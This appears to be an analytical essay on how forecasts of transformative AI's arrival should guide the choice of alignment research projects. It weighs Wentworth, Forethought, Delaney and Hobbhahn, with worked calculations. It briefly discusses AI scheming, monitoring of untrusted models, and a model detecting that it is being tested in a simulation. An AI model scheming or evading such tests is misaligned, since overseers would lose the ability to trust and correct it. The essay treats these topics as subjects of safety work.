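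He was rightly cautious about these results, which vary widely with the estimates used. The first model gives 0.12 with all the lowest estimates and 153 with all the highest. Probably none of his colleagues held either set of extremes, but he noted that switching from one person's estimates to another's could reverse the answer. The assumption about returns also has a large effect.

The ratio of probabilities has since changed a lot. Someone who now gives AI an 80% chance of arriving within 20 years and a 20% chance of arriving in the following 50 would use 4 instead of 0.22. With the other estimates unchanged, the first model gives 60 and the second 12, so both favour early AI. However, "within 20 years" includes both the three-year and the fifteen-year forecasts that researchers now disagree about. To use the method today, researchers would need to move the dividing line, perhaps to five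 years, and re-estimate every ratio.

### What the simple model leaves out

The comparison between A and B ignores what the researcher does after finishing A. If she could produce another tool worth 1 every year, she would have eight by the time B became useful, and B, worth 4, would never be the better choice. If, more realistically, each tool is worth half as much as the one before, the break-even median rises from 3.5 years to about 6. B may leave her some spare time too, because part of the wait before it becomes useful is for other people to believe and adopt the results.

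Partial results help B. If a quarter of its value arrives after three years and the rest after eight, the break-even median falls from 3.5 years to 2.5. A theory that is useful only once it is complete gets no such benefit. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) sets out a research programme meant to produce useful results along the way. Its long-term aim is a new type of AI with strong safety guarantees. In the short term, the researchers plan to build a guardrail that estimates the probability that carrying out a user's request will cause harm. They want the best available protection ready whenever it is needed.

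Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, also guessed that the stock of safety research loses about 3% of its value a year. They expected work on the language models of the time to lose value faster, with 1% to 30% of it still useful if AGI arrived in 2050. That is a loss of roughly 4% to 15% a year over 28 years.

Suppose that A loses 10% of its value for each year between its completion and the arrival of transformative AI, and B loses 3%. These losses mostly strengthen the case for B on timelines where B was already ahead. With a median of ten years, B goes from being worth 2.5 times as much as A to more than 4 times as much. The break-even median only falls from 3.5 years to about 3, because on short timelines neither project has much time to lose value.

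The simple model also treats the arrival of transformative AI as a strict deadline, but people will make important decisions about AI both before and after it. *Timelines to what?* reports Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research's estimate of when these decisions will happen. He places 15% of their importance before 2029, 25% from 2029 to 2032, 20% from 2033 to 2036 and 40% after 2036. A project that starts now and pays off in eight years would be in time for about half of the total importance. On those figures, B would be worth about 2 and A about 0.9.

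According to the essay, Greenblatt's median date for full automation of AI research is March 2031. If automation were a strict deadline with a constant yearly chance of arriving, that median would put B only slightly ahead of A. The larger advantage depends on a theory finished in 2034 still influencing decisions made after AI has taken over AI research. Research on how to share the benefits of AI might still be useful then, but a method for training the first automated researchers safely would probably be too late.

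Finally, a project's value depends on what everyone else has done. Cook and Corlouer assumed that the chance of a good outcome follows an S-shaped curve as preparation increases, so additional work changes the chance very little at first, a lot in the middle, and little again near the top. A modest near-term project could therefore be worth almost nothing if the field is far from ready, and a great deal if it is nearly ready.

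They used this curve to calculate how quickly funders should spend their money, and found that timelines mattered more if making AGI safe was hard. Moving the median arrival date from 2030 to 2040 cut the best spending rate for the 2020s from about 35% of funds a year to about 8% if the problem was hard, but only from about 25% to 18% if it was easy. These figures are rough, since the model has around 40 adjustable inputs and Cook says he spent as little as five minutes on some of them. A funder using the model would need a view about how hard alignment is as well as when AGI will arrive.

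## Does the date matter, or the kind of AI that arrives?

Every calculation in the last section began with a forecast of when AI will arrive. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who works mainly on theory, argues in *AGI Timelines Are Mostly Not Strategically Relevant To Alignment* (August 2022) that most such forecasts should make no difference to what his colleagues work on. He considers only the date of AGI and sets aside how fast takeoff would be.

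### Two thresholds

Wentworth's first premise is that, at any given time, it would take about 18 months to build the best current alignment idea, run some basic tests and deploy it. He suspects six months would be enough, but allows the extra year because people underestimate how long projects take. He told a commenter who asked for his reasoning that complicated software projects generally take this long, and that if one takes longer, either the engineers have run into an unsolved research problem or somebody is managing them badly.

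He therefore thinks that anyone who expects takeoff in more than 18 months has time to look for a better idea and should try to improve the field's basic understanding, whether through theory, experiments or engineering.

The threshold is longer for decisions about recruiting. A research group can recruit a brilliant beginner who needs three to five years of study, or an experienced person who can contribute now but is unlikely to get much better. If AGI is more than about five years away, Wentworth would invest heavily in recruitment and mentoring. He concludes that whether AGI is 10, 30 or 100 years away may matter a lot for humanity's chances of survival but changes few decisions.

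In the comments he put the rule in terms of probability: timelines matter if there is a nontrivial chance of takeoff within about 18 months. The trouble is that medians of 10 and 100 years can imply very different chances of an early arrival. If AI is equally likely to arrive in any year, as in the simple model above, the chances are:

| Median (years) | Arrival within 18 months | Arrival within 5 years |
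|---|---|---|
| 3 | 29% | 69% |
| 10 | 10% | 29% |
| 30 | 3% | 11% |
| 100 | 1% | 3% |

Wentworth would probably call the 18-month figures too high, since he thought most forecasters in 2022 were very confident that takeoff was further off than that. This reply is fair for the first threshold but weaker for the second. The commenter sudo asked Wentworth what he would think if deployment took five years. Wentworth said he would then care a little about the difference between 10 and 100 years, but still mostly not about the difference between 30 and 100.

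The 18-month figure also applies only to ideas that are ready to build. If an unsolved research problem makes a project take longer, Wentworth counts it as a search for better ideas. Eighteen months leaves little time to persuade a developer, too. In the earlier example, five of the monitoring tool's twelve months went to convincing a developer and getting the tool adopted.

Sudo pointed out that people can work on the delay. Paying engineers to put the best current idea into commercial models might be a waste on long timelines but very important on short ones. Another commenter, Jack R, asked whether AI would do more of the deployment work as AGI approached. Wentworth replied that this would further shorten the period in which timelines matter.

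Wentworth limited his claim to alignment research, and Zach Stein-Perlman warned that readers would stretch it to cover policy, where he thought timelines did affect priorities. Wentworth had doubts about whether they mattered for policy either. If someone bought up chip companies to slow AI down, for example, he guessed that new companies would enter the market within about five years, so the plan would be the same whether AI was forecast to be 30 years away or 100. Other political work takes longer to produce results. Forethought argues that supporting candidates for state or junior national office is worth more if AI arrives in 2035 or 2045, because by then they may have moved up to more influential posts.

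### Problems that many approaches share

Sudo also thought "develop better ideas" was vague advice, because some ideas are worth developing only on certain timelines. A definition of agency might take years to become useful but then be very valuable, while a better way to confine an AI system could be ready soon but might gain people only a few weeks. Sudo compared this with self-driving cars. A company that wants an impressive demonstration quickly will rely on detailed maps, extra sensors, special road markings and a long list of rules for awkward cases. A company that wants to solve driving in general would probably train a model to handle the whole task.

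This is a good objection. A three-year project and a twenty-year project can both improve the field's basic understanding, and the break-even calculation showed that the choice between them can depend on when AI arrives.

Wentworth agreed that this was a crux. He expects the foundational progress that matters to come mostly from solving what he calls convergent subproblems, which block many approaches. Solving one makes several new strategies possible, so the research becomes useful in steps and the researcher doesn't have to rely on a particular date. His own work on abstraction grew out of questions about agency, but he thought it might also help people build interpretability tools, or find the part of an AI system that searches for ways to reach a goal and give that part a better goal. If a theory of agency solved no shared problem, he would doubt that it was on the right path.

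He was still following this strategy at the end of 2025. *The Plan − 2025 Update* describes his main subject, natural abstraction, the idea that some ways of summarising the world suit any observer. His example is a gas in a box. The molecules collide so chaotically that small uncertainties about them grow until only the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume are useful for prediction. A human, an alien and a superintelligence would all arrive at the same summary. If AI systems form many of their concepts this way, a theory of those concepts could be useful whatever the systems' design.

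That would suit a researcher who is unsure of the date, if she picks the right subproblem and partial results are useful before the theory is complete. So far there is little evidence on either point. The update reports progress on "natural latents", a mathematical way to identify the information that separate parts of a system share, but it calls the search for the next step wide open and describes no tool built on the theory.

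One commenter on the update doubted that natural latents were much progress, and argued that concepts such as love and humour depend on the kind of mind that holds them, so an AI with a different design might not find them natural. If so, the theory could work well for gases and trees but still miss some of the concepts needed to describe what people value.

### Dates as evidence about architecture

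In the most popular reply to Wentworth's 2022 post, Daniel Paleka thought that whether AGI takes less than 10 years or 10 to 30 is closely correlated with whether the first dangerous systems will look like current ones. This matters for research that depends on a model's architecture, the basic design of its network. Interpretability methods made for transformers might fail completely on another architecture. Paleka thought only one insight from Anthropic's 2022 interpretability papers, about superposition, had a chance of carrying over. In superposition, a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by overlapping them.

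Wentworth agreed that the architecture was highly relevant, and said evidence about it was the main benefit of work on timelines. But he thought researchers should ask about it directly, because the date depends on which architecture takes off first, not the other way round. Adam Jermyn disagreed. If humanity permanently lost the ability to make chips, he said, he would expect AGI much later, and the delay would affect the architecture by giving researchers time to invent more efficient designs.

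A researcher choosing a project can use the correlation between when AI arrives and what kind it is without knowing which causes which. Suppose she thinks the first dangerous system has a 90% chance of being a transformer if it arrives within five years, and a 40% chance if it arrives later. If she thinks early arrival has a 20% chance, her overall probability of a transformer is 50%. If new evidence raises her probability of early arrival to 70%, her probability of a transformer rises to 75%, and a method that works only on transformers becomes 1.5 times as valuable.

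A researcher would have less use for the date if she could find out which AI architecture will take off first. But Thane Ruthenis warned that studying this question could easily give AI companies ideas for improving their systems. Forecasting the date carries less of that risk.

A follow-up post, *Timelines ARE relevant to alignment research (timelines 2 of ?)*, mostly accepts Wentworth's premises but rejects his conclusion. It distinguishes three kinds of takeoff by how much AI contributes to building its successor. In a slow takeoff, AI doesn't help enough to make each improvement come sooner than the last. In a fast takeoff, improvements do come faster and faster, but each new generation still needs an expensive training run, so people have time to test it. In an explosive takeoff, the AI modifies itself with little extra computing power, and people might lose control within a month or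 two.

The post puts the chance of the explosive case at about 5% in the next five years and 10% in the five after that. Spread evenly, 5% over five years is about 1.5% in 18 months, which Wentworth might reasonably ignore. But the post also says this kind of takeoff would probably come from an unusual source, such as a group copying the human brain or a small academic team with a new algorithm. AI could therefore arrive early and still look unfamiliar, the opposite of the pattern Paleka described.

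The project it recommends would suit either pattern. Researchers would build a secure environment for testing AI systems, where they could record a system's internal activity, run the system very slowly, wipe its memory and repeat a test, or switch off parts of its network. None of this depends much on the AI's architecture, and the environment would still be useful even if they built it too early. A commenter added that the tests could become worthless if the AI worked out that it was in a simulation.

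Events since 2022 fit Paleka's pattern better. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* describes a transformer that uses only some of its parameters for each piece of text. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) describes a model based on Gemini 3.5 Flash. Even DiffusionGemma is a transformer built on an earlier Gemma model, according to NVIDIA's *DiffusionGemma 26B A4B IT* (2026). It refines many words at once, while most language models write them one at a time. This is a small sample, and all three models are Google's.

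A method may not carry over to a new model even if the architecture is shared. A tool written for a network that uses all its parameters on every input may need changes before it works on one that uses only a few. Reasoning models do much of their problem-solving in the text they write before answering, so an account of how a model picks its next word explains less of their behaviour than it did for the models of 2022. The architecture may also change during takeoff. If AI systems take over AI research, they could find better designs quickly, and a method made for transformers might work on the first automated researchers but fail on their successors.

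Preparing for a particular design is harder when AI is further away. tlevin notes that researchers who plan for longer timelines have to speculate about conditions that may be quite different from today's. Someone who expects AI in thirty years has good reason to work on Wentworth's shared subproblems rather than on a better tool for transformers.

### Whether it is too late for theory

Jacob Cannell objected that theorists may have missed their chance. He said contributions to a new technology tend to arrive in order of abstraction, from exploratory science to engineering. Others had worked out the basic principles of aerodynamics decades before the Wright brothers tested their aircraft. If AGI is less than ten years away, he argued, most of the key theory already exists in fields such as statistics, optimisation and neuroscience. Someone starting a research career that will produce nothing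 for five years would be too late to influence the team that builds AGI. If AGI is less than five years away, he suggested becoming more of an engineer or getting to know the people who will matter.

The history of flight only partly supports his argument. In 1904, the year after the Wrights' first powered flight, Ludwig Prandtl presented his theory of the boundary layer, the thin layer of air next to a wing that accounts for much of its drag. Engineers used it to design better aircraft for decades. The comparison also concerns the theory needed to make a technology work, not the theory needed to make it safe. Safety theory can come later as long as the early failures are survivable, and many alignment researchers fear that with AI they won't be.

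Cannell's argument is more convincing about influence. A developer that has already chosen its architecture and training methods has less reason to adopt a theory that would change them. This is a bigger concern for a newcomer who needs five more years of study than for an established theorist who could finish something next year.

Some experienced researchers still pursue theory. In *Sequent*, Irving, Alex HT and colleagues announced a large non-profit organisation in 2026 to work on both theory and experiments, though they think superintelligence may arrive within a few years. They doubt that the AI companies' experimental programmes can give much confidence in advance that training a superintelligent system will go well, and they accept that all their own approaches could fail too.

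### The thresholds in late 2026

Wentworth's 18-month threshold caused no trouble for people who followed his advice in 2022, since no takeoff had come by early 2024. The five-year threshold looks worse, because a beginner who started in August 2022 and needed five years of study would be ready in August 2027, the year Lifland and colleagues expect the Superhuman AI Researcher. In 2022, though, even Kokotajlo's median forecast was 2029, which was beyond the threshold.

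Counted from December 2026, the thresholds fall in mid-2028 and at the end of 2031. The latest forecast from Lifland's group puts substantial probability before mid-2028. Redwood Research gave full automation of AI research a little under a 30% chance by the end of 2028, about twice its previous estimate, and its median falls before the end of 2031. Timelines matter by Wentworth's own rule if these forecasts are right, but they still matter little for someone who agrees with the Forecasting Research Institute's experts, who expect AGI much later.

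The rule is less helpful for deciding what to do next. If takeoff has a 50% chance of coming within 18 months, a researcher has reason to build the best current idea and reason to look for a better one, and the argument doesn't show how to weigh them. She has to estimate what each project is worth, the calculation Wentworth hoped to avoid.

At the end of 2025, he chose to keep working on foundational questions until "very late in the game". If timelines were short, he would give some of the work to AI systems, but he expected human understanding to remain the main limit, because people would have to tell real progress from plausible nonsense. He wrote this before Lifland's group moved its forecast to 2027.

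In a comment on the 2022 post, ryan_b warned against switching projects on a fixed schedule. Someone who forecast AGI in five years and allowed a year and a half for deployment should not start building after three and a half years just because that time has passed. She should check whether the developments her forecast depended on have happened. METR's estimate of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic is one such check, and evaluators can repeat it without first agreeing on when AGI will arrive.

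## Should a researcher plan for the likeliest date or the one where work counts most?

A researcher estimating a project's value has to decide which AI arrival dates to judge it by. The most likely date may not be the best choice, because her work might do much more good if AI arrives at some other time.

Suppose a researcher gives transformative AI a 25% chance of arriving in 2028 and a 75% chance of arriving in 2045. She could write a detailed safety plan for the companies that lead the field today, or work on the theory of agency. Few people are preparing for 2028, so the plan would be worth 4 if AI arrives then. By 2045 most of its advice will be out of date, and it would be worth 0.2. The theory would come too late to help if AI arrives in 2028. In 2045 it would be worth 1, because many other people will have worked on it by then.

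| Project | Leverage if AI arrives in 2028 (25%) | Leverage if AI arrives in 2045 (75%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | 4 | 0.2 | 1.15 |
| Theory of agency | 0 | 1 | 0.75 |

She calculates each project's expected value by multiplying the probability of each date by the project's leverage on that date and adding the results. She should write the plan, even though 2028 is only a third as likely as the other date. The theory is the better choice only if she puts the chance of 2028 below one in six.

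The earlier comparison of projects A and B assumed that each project's value didn't depend on when AI arrived, as long as the researcher finished in time. Using leverage allows that value to vary with the arrival date. A project has no leverage if AI arrives before it is finished, so multiplying by the survival probability as well would count lateness twice.

tlevin applied this kind of weighting to Ryan Greenblatt's estimate of when people will make the most important decisions about AI. The essay counts work before 2029 three times as heavily as work from 2029 to 2036, and work after 2036 a third as heavily. The share of importance before 2029 then rises from 15% to 44%, and the share after 2036 falls from 40% to 13%. The midpoint moves from about the start of 2035 to early 2030.

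The multipliers may be totally wrong, as tlevin warns. They come from a 2024 internal survey that asked a slightly different question. With multipliers of 2 and ½, the midpoint would be late 2031. But even a small multiplier can settle a close decision. In the earlier example of the master's degree, the student is 40% more effective from 2029 to 2036, a period with 45% of the total importance, so she gains the equivalent of 18% of the total. She loses 15% by being a student until 2029. If the early years count just 1.2 times as much as later ones, her net gain disappears.

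### Reasons to plan for an early date

The usual argument for planning for an early date is that few people are preparing for it. This is partly because a later date leaves more time to prepare. Take ten researchers who think AI will arrive in either five years or ten, with equal probability. If they divide their work evenly between the two dates for the first five years and AI doesn't arrive, they will spend the next five entirely on the later date. The early date will have received 25 person-years of work and the later one 75. To give each date 50, they would have to spend the first five years on the early date alone.

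Growth in the field makes the difference larger. Forethought estimates that the effective altruism community, which supplies many of the people and much of the money in AI safety, has grown 10–25% a year. If the total work done on alignment grows at that rate, it will be 2 to 6 times as large by 2035 as by 2027, and roughly 6 to 55 times as large by 2045. Under Cotton-Barratt's assumption that each doubling of total work helps equally, the value of an extra year of work falls in the same proportion.

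That probably overstates the effect, because nobody knows how fast the field will grow. Cotton-Barratt points out that the calculation should use the average of one divided by the total work, not one divided by the average total. Suppose the total by 2045 is equally likely to be 20 times the 2027 total or, if people lose interest, about the same. Work for 2045 is then worth either a twentieth as much as work for 2027 or just as much, which averages to a little over half. Using the average total, which is 10.5 times the 2027 total, would give only about a tenth.

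An early arrival may also be more dangerous. Forethought expects takeoff to be faster if AI arrives soon, partly because the quickest ways for AI to improve itself, such as writing better software, will probably be automated before slower ones, such as building chip factories. Many plans for preventing an AI takeover use weaker, trusted models to monitor and help train stronger ones, which works less well if capabilities rise quickly. But AI that arrives soon will probably resemble current models, which learn a good deal about human values from human writing. Developers might find it harder to give those values to a system that had learned only by playing strategy games.

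The higher risk from early AI is a reason to plan for an early date only if people can reduce that risk. In *What timelines to act on*, Oscar Delaney gives one argument for planning for early arrival and another for planning for late arrival, and which is stronger depends on how pessimistic the researcher is. Suppose two researchers each give early arrival a 30% chance. The optimist thinks the risk of catastrophe is 20% if AI arrives early and 2% if it arrives late, so early arrival accounts for about four-fifths of the total risk she estimates. The pessimist puts the risks at 99% and 80%. About 98% of the chance of survival she estimates comes from cases where AI arrives late, so she may do more good by preparing for those.

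Today's researchers also have a better idea of whom to influence. If AI arrives soon, tlevin notes, people can probably name the companies and countries that will build it, the techniques they will use and the politicians who will be in charge. Many safety researchers already work at the leading developers or collaborate with them. Forethought expects their influence to shrink as the field becomes more crowded, governments take control of projects or the lead passes to China.

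Finally, a plan for an early date is easier to abandon, because a researcher still has time to make a new plan if AI progress turns out to be slow. A researcher who planned for a late date may not have time if progress turns out to be fast. Delaney makes an exception for work such as community building, which nobody can rush at the end.

### Reasons to plan for a later date

More time lets people accumulate money, skills and knowledge. Forethought notes that if AI arrives in 2035 or 2045 instead of 2027, researchers will have another eight to eighteen years of progress in fields such as mathematics and cybersecurity, perhaps with help from AI. They may also find problems that matter more than the ones they know about. People have analysed some threats in depth only in the last few years, including the use of AI to stage a coup.

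Many people in AI safety are near the start of their careers, and Delaney expects them to have more influence later. Some work, perhaps including certain international agreements, also has to happen in sequence. Someone who thinks the Trump administration is unusually unlikely to regulate AI might expect to achieve more under a later administration.

Several of these points are about how much good people will do in total if AI arrives late, which doesn't settle what a researcher should do this year. If she will be far more skilled in 2033, she can wait until then to prepare for a 2035 arrival and spend this year preparing for a 2027 one. Such growth is a reason to plan for a later date now only if this year's work contributes to it, for example by training other researchers, or if the work takes so long that she must begin early. Forethought makes the related point that putting off all long-timeline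 work has drawbacks.

### Three scenarios and two kinds of impact

In a January 2026 Forethought note on leverage, William MacAskill and Mia Taylor compared three scenarios, in which developers fully automate AI R&D by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. They set aside how likely each scenario is.

In the 2027 scenario, one of the current leading American companies very probably develops transformative AI first, and takeoff is fast. Governments and most industries still make limited use of AI, and no binding international agreement covers transformative AI. The AI safety community is fairly rich from its investments in AI companies but can't spend most of the money well in time.

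By 2035, the leaders might be different companies or a government project, and China has a substantial chance of being ahead, especially if it can make its own advanced chips. Institutions will have had about a decade to get used to AI at the level of early 2026. In the 2045 scenario, the United States and China are about equally likely to lead. Takeoff is probably slower, which may give people time to use large amounts of human-level AI labour for safety work.

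The note separates work that prevents an AI takeover from work that makes the future better if no takeover happens, such as preventing coups or helping the public reason well. A footnote to the newsletter version, Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?*, gives a formula for the two together:

gain = (*P*ₓ − *P*) × *K* + *P*ₓ × (*K*ₓ − *K*)

*P* is the chance of avoiding takeover without the extra work, and *P*ₓ is the chance with it. *K* and *K*ₓ are the value of the future if people avoid takeover, without and with the extra work. The scale for *K* and *K*ₓ runs from 0 (a future after takeover) to 1 (the best achievable future).

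People who argue about leverage usually compare only how much they can reduce the risk, *P*ₓ − *P*. The formula multiplies this by *K*, because preventing a takeover does more good if the future would otherwise go well. Most alignment research aims to prevent takeover, so *K* is the relevant term here.

To estimate *K* for each date, Forethought assumes that nearly all the expected value lies in futures close to the best possible. MacAskill and Taylor each guessed the chance of overcoming each of four obstacles to such a future. Each guess is conditional on people having avoided takeover and overcome the obstacles higher in the table.

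| Estimate | Taylor, 2027 | Taylor, 2035 | Taylor, 2045 | MacAskill, 2027 | MacAskill, 2035 | MacAskill, 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 people controlling almost everything does not happen | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe, such as war or a pandemic | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Enough people in power start with good enough values | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
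| People reflect well and groups with different values strike good bargains | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
| Value of the future without takeover | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

Taylor's reasoning for the top row explains why the middle date comes out best. She thinks one country may gain a decisive lead over all others. If that country were China, she puts the risk of power becoming extremely concentrated at about 50%. For the United States, she puts it at 22% in the 2027 scenario and 10% in the 2035 one. With a 10% chance of Chinese dominance and an 85% chance of American dominance in 2027, the total risk is about 24%. By 2035 a slower takeoff and better preparation have made an American coup less likely, but by 2045 the higher chance of Chinese dominance outweighs this improvement.

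Taylor's estimates of the future's value are three to five times MacAskill's, mainly because MacAskill sets a higher bar for good enough values. This hardly affects the choice of date, which depends only on how the scenarios compare. Taylor's estimate for 2035 is 1.29 times her estimate for 2027 (0.27 ÷ 0.21), and MacAskill's is 1.54 times his. Someone who could cut the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would therefore need to cut it in the 2027 scenario by 1.29 points on Taylor's estimates, or 1.54 on MacAskill's, to do as much good.

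For work on improving the future, the formula multiplies the improvement by the chance of avoiding takeover, which Forethought expects to be higher at later dates. If that chance were 60% in 2027 and 90% in 2045, the same improvement would be worth 1.5 times as much in 2045. Forethought tentatively recommends that people doing this work plan for dates around 2045, but is unsure whether such work could achieve as large an improvement then.

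### How easily the ranking changes

MacAskill and Taylor put little trust in their figures and regard the formula as more important. They had expected later dates to have the highest value, until they considered how much more likely Chinese dominance becomes by then. They now think a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could have put 2027 first.

The figures are fragile. Forethought names extreme concentration of power as the main reason the 2027 future is worth less, but the top row raises Taylor's value for 2035 by only about 5%. The bottom two estimates, for values and for reflection, raise it by about 25%. Part of that increase also concerns power, because Taylor fears that about a hundred people might control most resources if AI arrives very early. But she calls her numbers for both estimates "illegible guesses", and MacAskill is particularly unsure about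 reflection.

Changing just one of these guesses can reverse the ranking. If Taylor lowered her 2035 estimate for reflection from 55% to 42%, the 2027 and 2035 futures would have equal value. At 40%, the figure she gives for 2045, the 2027 future would be worth more. MacAskill's ranking is a little less sensitive, since his estimate would have to fall from 41.6% to about 27%.

The 2045 result also contains a small error. Taylor's four estimates multiply to 0.157, not 0.14, so work on a 2045 arrival would have to reduce risk by about 75% more than work on a 2035 arrival, not 93% more as the note says. Chinese dominance also matters less to her top row than the note's emphasis suggests. If the chances of Chinese and American dominance were the same in 2045 as in 2027, her method would give about 0.19, still below her figures for the two earlier dates. But her guesses about values and reflection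 also depend partly on China, and would probably rise.

### Why researchers and funders might choose differently

For people who already know the field and can start immediately, Forethought thinks it plausible that the extra risk reduction on short timelines exceeds 30–50%. The growth calculation above supports this. In it, an extra year of work was 2 to 6 times as valuable for a 2027 arrival as for a 2035 one, well over the 1.29 or 1.54 times needed.

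The end of 2027 was almost two years away when the note came out, but now, in December 2026, it is about thirteen months away. The monitoring tool in the earlier example takes a year to come into use, so even a short delay would push it past that date. A researcher who already works with a developer's monitoring team could still finish in time, but someone who has to learn the subject first probably couldn't.

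Money is harder to use quickly. Forethought doubts that funders could usefully spend tens of billions of dollars before an early arrival, because new organisations need time to hire and train people. If AI arrives in 2035, funders can increase their grants gradually. A slower takeoff may also give them a long period in which to pay for human-level AI researchers. Once an AI system can do a job, a funder can employ as many equally skilled copies as the budget allows. The note therefore advises funders to plan for dates closer to 2035.

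This difference may already be shrinking. In Redwood Research's experiments in early 2026, AI systems carried out some straightforward safety research, so a funder can buy part of this labour now. Good judgement is harder to buy, and a large budget won't help much if experienced researchers still have to choose every project and check the results.

Funders may also lose more by expecting AI too late than by expecting it too early. Cook (2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, modelled a funder that is almost certain of one timeline, then becomes almost certain of another and changes its spending to match. The change raised the value of the funder's spending by 40% when it moved from medium to short timelines, and by 20% when it moved from short to medium. These results use Cook's best guesses for the model's inputs.

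### Putting the probabilities back in

The thresholds of 1.29 and 1.54 apply if 2027 and 2035 are equally likely. Someone who thinks 2035 is four times as likely has to multiply them by four, so to justify planning for 2027, her work would need to reduce risk about 5 or 6 times as much in that scenario as in the 2035 one. That is near the top of the 2-to-6 range, so she should probably plan for 2035. In their November 2026 update, Lifland and his colleagues moved their forecast for the Superhuman AI Researcher to 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development. Someone who agrees with that update doesn't face this trade-off in direct work on preventing takeover, because the early date is both the likeliest and the one where that work counts most.

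Delaney thinks the reasons to focus on early dates are a bit stronger overall, and suggests planning for the 30th percentile of a forecast, the date by which AI has a 30% chance of arriving. In Greenblatt's forecast for the full automation of AI research, that date is around early 2029, about two years before his median.

This is close to what moderate multipliers imply. Weighting Greenblatt's decisions with multipliers of 2 and ½ puts the midpoint at about the 32nd percentile of his original estimate, and tlevin's multipliers of 3 and ⅓ put it at about the 22nd. A researcher who plans for the 30th percentile is therefore assuming that early work counts perhaps twice as much as later work. If she thinks the advantage is smaller, she should plan for a date nearer her median.

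The best percentile of a timeline forecast to plan around varies from person to person. Delaney argues that people at leading AI developers and in key government posts should focus more on very short timelines, and secondary-school students on longer ones, even if they all share the same forecast. The developers' staff can act within months, while the students will be able to do much more in ten years than they can now.

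The advantage of planning for an early date also depends on how many others have chosen it. In 2015 Cotton-Barratt suspected that too few had, partly because people hate looking silly, and decades of preparation would seem wasted if the early arrival never came. By 2026, tlevin was unsure whether the field's effort was far from the leverage-weighted shares, which put 44% before 2029. If the effort is already close to those shares, one more researcher preparing for an early date will add less than the growth figures imply.

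## Which research is favoured if transformative AI is a few years away?

A researcher who plans for transformative AI to arrive early needs a project that will be useful soon. Suppose her median estimate for its arrival is two years from now, and that each year it has the same chance of arriving if it hasn't already. A one-year project then has a 71% chance of being ready in time, and a three-year project has a 35% chance.

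### Four useful features

If transformative AI is only a few years away, it will probably resemble today's systems, so the projects most likely to help are those that apply to such systems.

She also needs work she can test on current systems. Tests make it easier to convince a developer, as with the monitoring tool, and an early failure gives her time to try something else.

A safety measure has to put little burden on the developer that adopts it. It takes engineers' time and computing power, and customers complain when it blocks their harmless requests. If a clear test and a small burden cut the time for persuasion and adoption of the monitoring tool from five months to one, its chance of being ready in time rises from 71% to 79%.

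Short timelines also favour projects whose partial results are useful. On the same forecast, a two-year project has a 50% chance of finishing before transformative AI arrives. If half of its value is available after six months, its expected value rises by about a third.

### Hobbhahn's plan

In *What's the short timeline plan?* (January 2025), Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research asked what an AI company should do if it expected to build AGI by 2027 and would accept no more than three months' delay. He thought the published plans were far too thin.

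In his scenario, which was also his median forecast, AI could replace a top researcher at an AI company in 2027. A year later, companies would be running between 10,000 and a million automated researchers. He thought even people with longer timelines should give this scenario perhaps a 10% chance, and that this was enough to need a plan.

He set two minimum goals. One is to prevent theft of the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that a thief could use to run a copy. The other is to ensure that the first AI that greatly speeds up research is not successfully scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend.

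Hobbhahn assumed that researchers would make no major breakthroughs in the two or three years available, governments would agree to no major treaties, and AGI would still be a transformer. On those assumptions, most of the useful work consists of improving existing tools and getting them to work on real systems. He sorted this work into two layers.

| Layer 1: essential | Layer 2: important, but lower priority |
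|---|---|
| Keeping AI systems' written reasoning readable and accurate | Better versions of current alignment training |
| Monitoring and limiting what untrusted models can do | Interpretability and scalable oversight |
| Understanding why and when models scheme | Publishing the reasoning behind companies' safety plans |
| Evaluations | A company culture that puts safety first |
| Security against theft | |

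Hobbhahn put interpretability in the second layer because he thought that working out the fundamentals first was too risky if timelines are short, though defenders of basic science disagree. He still wanted some interpretability work to continue, especially applied work such as using the best current methods to build a detector of bad behaviour for a company's most advanced model.

One commenter thought Hobbhahn had exaggerated how much depended on each item in the first layer. The commenter argued that being able to read an AI system's reasoning and monitoring it well would very likely be enough to stop the first such system from scheming successfully. Hobbhahn agreed he should have said that leaving out an item would mean more risk than humanity ought to accept, not that catastrophe would follow. A researcher should therefore not treat all five items as equally urgent, and can ask how much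 risk remains once the others are in place.

Another commenter, Akash, objected that the plan assumes governments won't act in time and so leaves out the work that might get them to act. He would add demonstrations of dangerous capabilities, briefings for senior officials, and draft proposals for governments to use if they suddenly became more worried. He thought nobody should be confident that the US government would not intervene, since ChatGPT had drawn far more official attention than many people expected. Hobbhahn replied that he would love to see someone write such a plan.

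Akash's objection is good, but it changes the list of projects more than the features those projects need. A demonstration of a dangerous capability uses a current model, produces a result officials can see for themselves, and doesn't require a developer to adopt anything.

### Jurkovic's advice and his predictions

At about the same time, Nikola Jurkovic, who later contributed to METR's measurements of AI capabilities, published advice for people who expected AGI in three years. He defined AGI as AI able to do 95% of the remote work of 2022. He told researchers outside AI companies to multiply the importance of a research direction by the chance that an AI company would use the results. One rough test was whether the company's staff would share the work on their internal messaging system.

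Multiplying each project's value by its chance of adoption can change which project ranks higher. A project worth 10 if adopted, with a 5% chance of adoption, has an expected value of 0.5, while a project worth 2 with a 50% chance has an expected value of 1. Jurkovic expected people outside the AI companies to have little influence once AI systems were doing most of the research, partly because governments would restrict what the companies could share.

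His forecast included several predictions with dates.

| Date | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | About 85% on SWE-bench, a test of fixing faults in real software | 80.9% at the end of 2025 |
| June 2025 | About 1.1 on RE-Bench, a test of machine-learning research on which human experts set the score of 1 | 1.13 at the end of 2025 |
| End of 2026 | AI competently does coding tasks that take several days | Tasks of about a working week in METR's tests, with weaker results at real work |
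| Late 2026 | The US government puts the leading companies under oversight close to nationalisation | Has not happened |
| End of 2027 | AGI | Not yet due |

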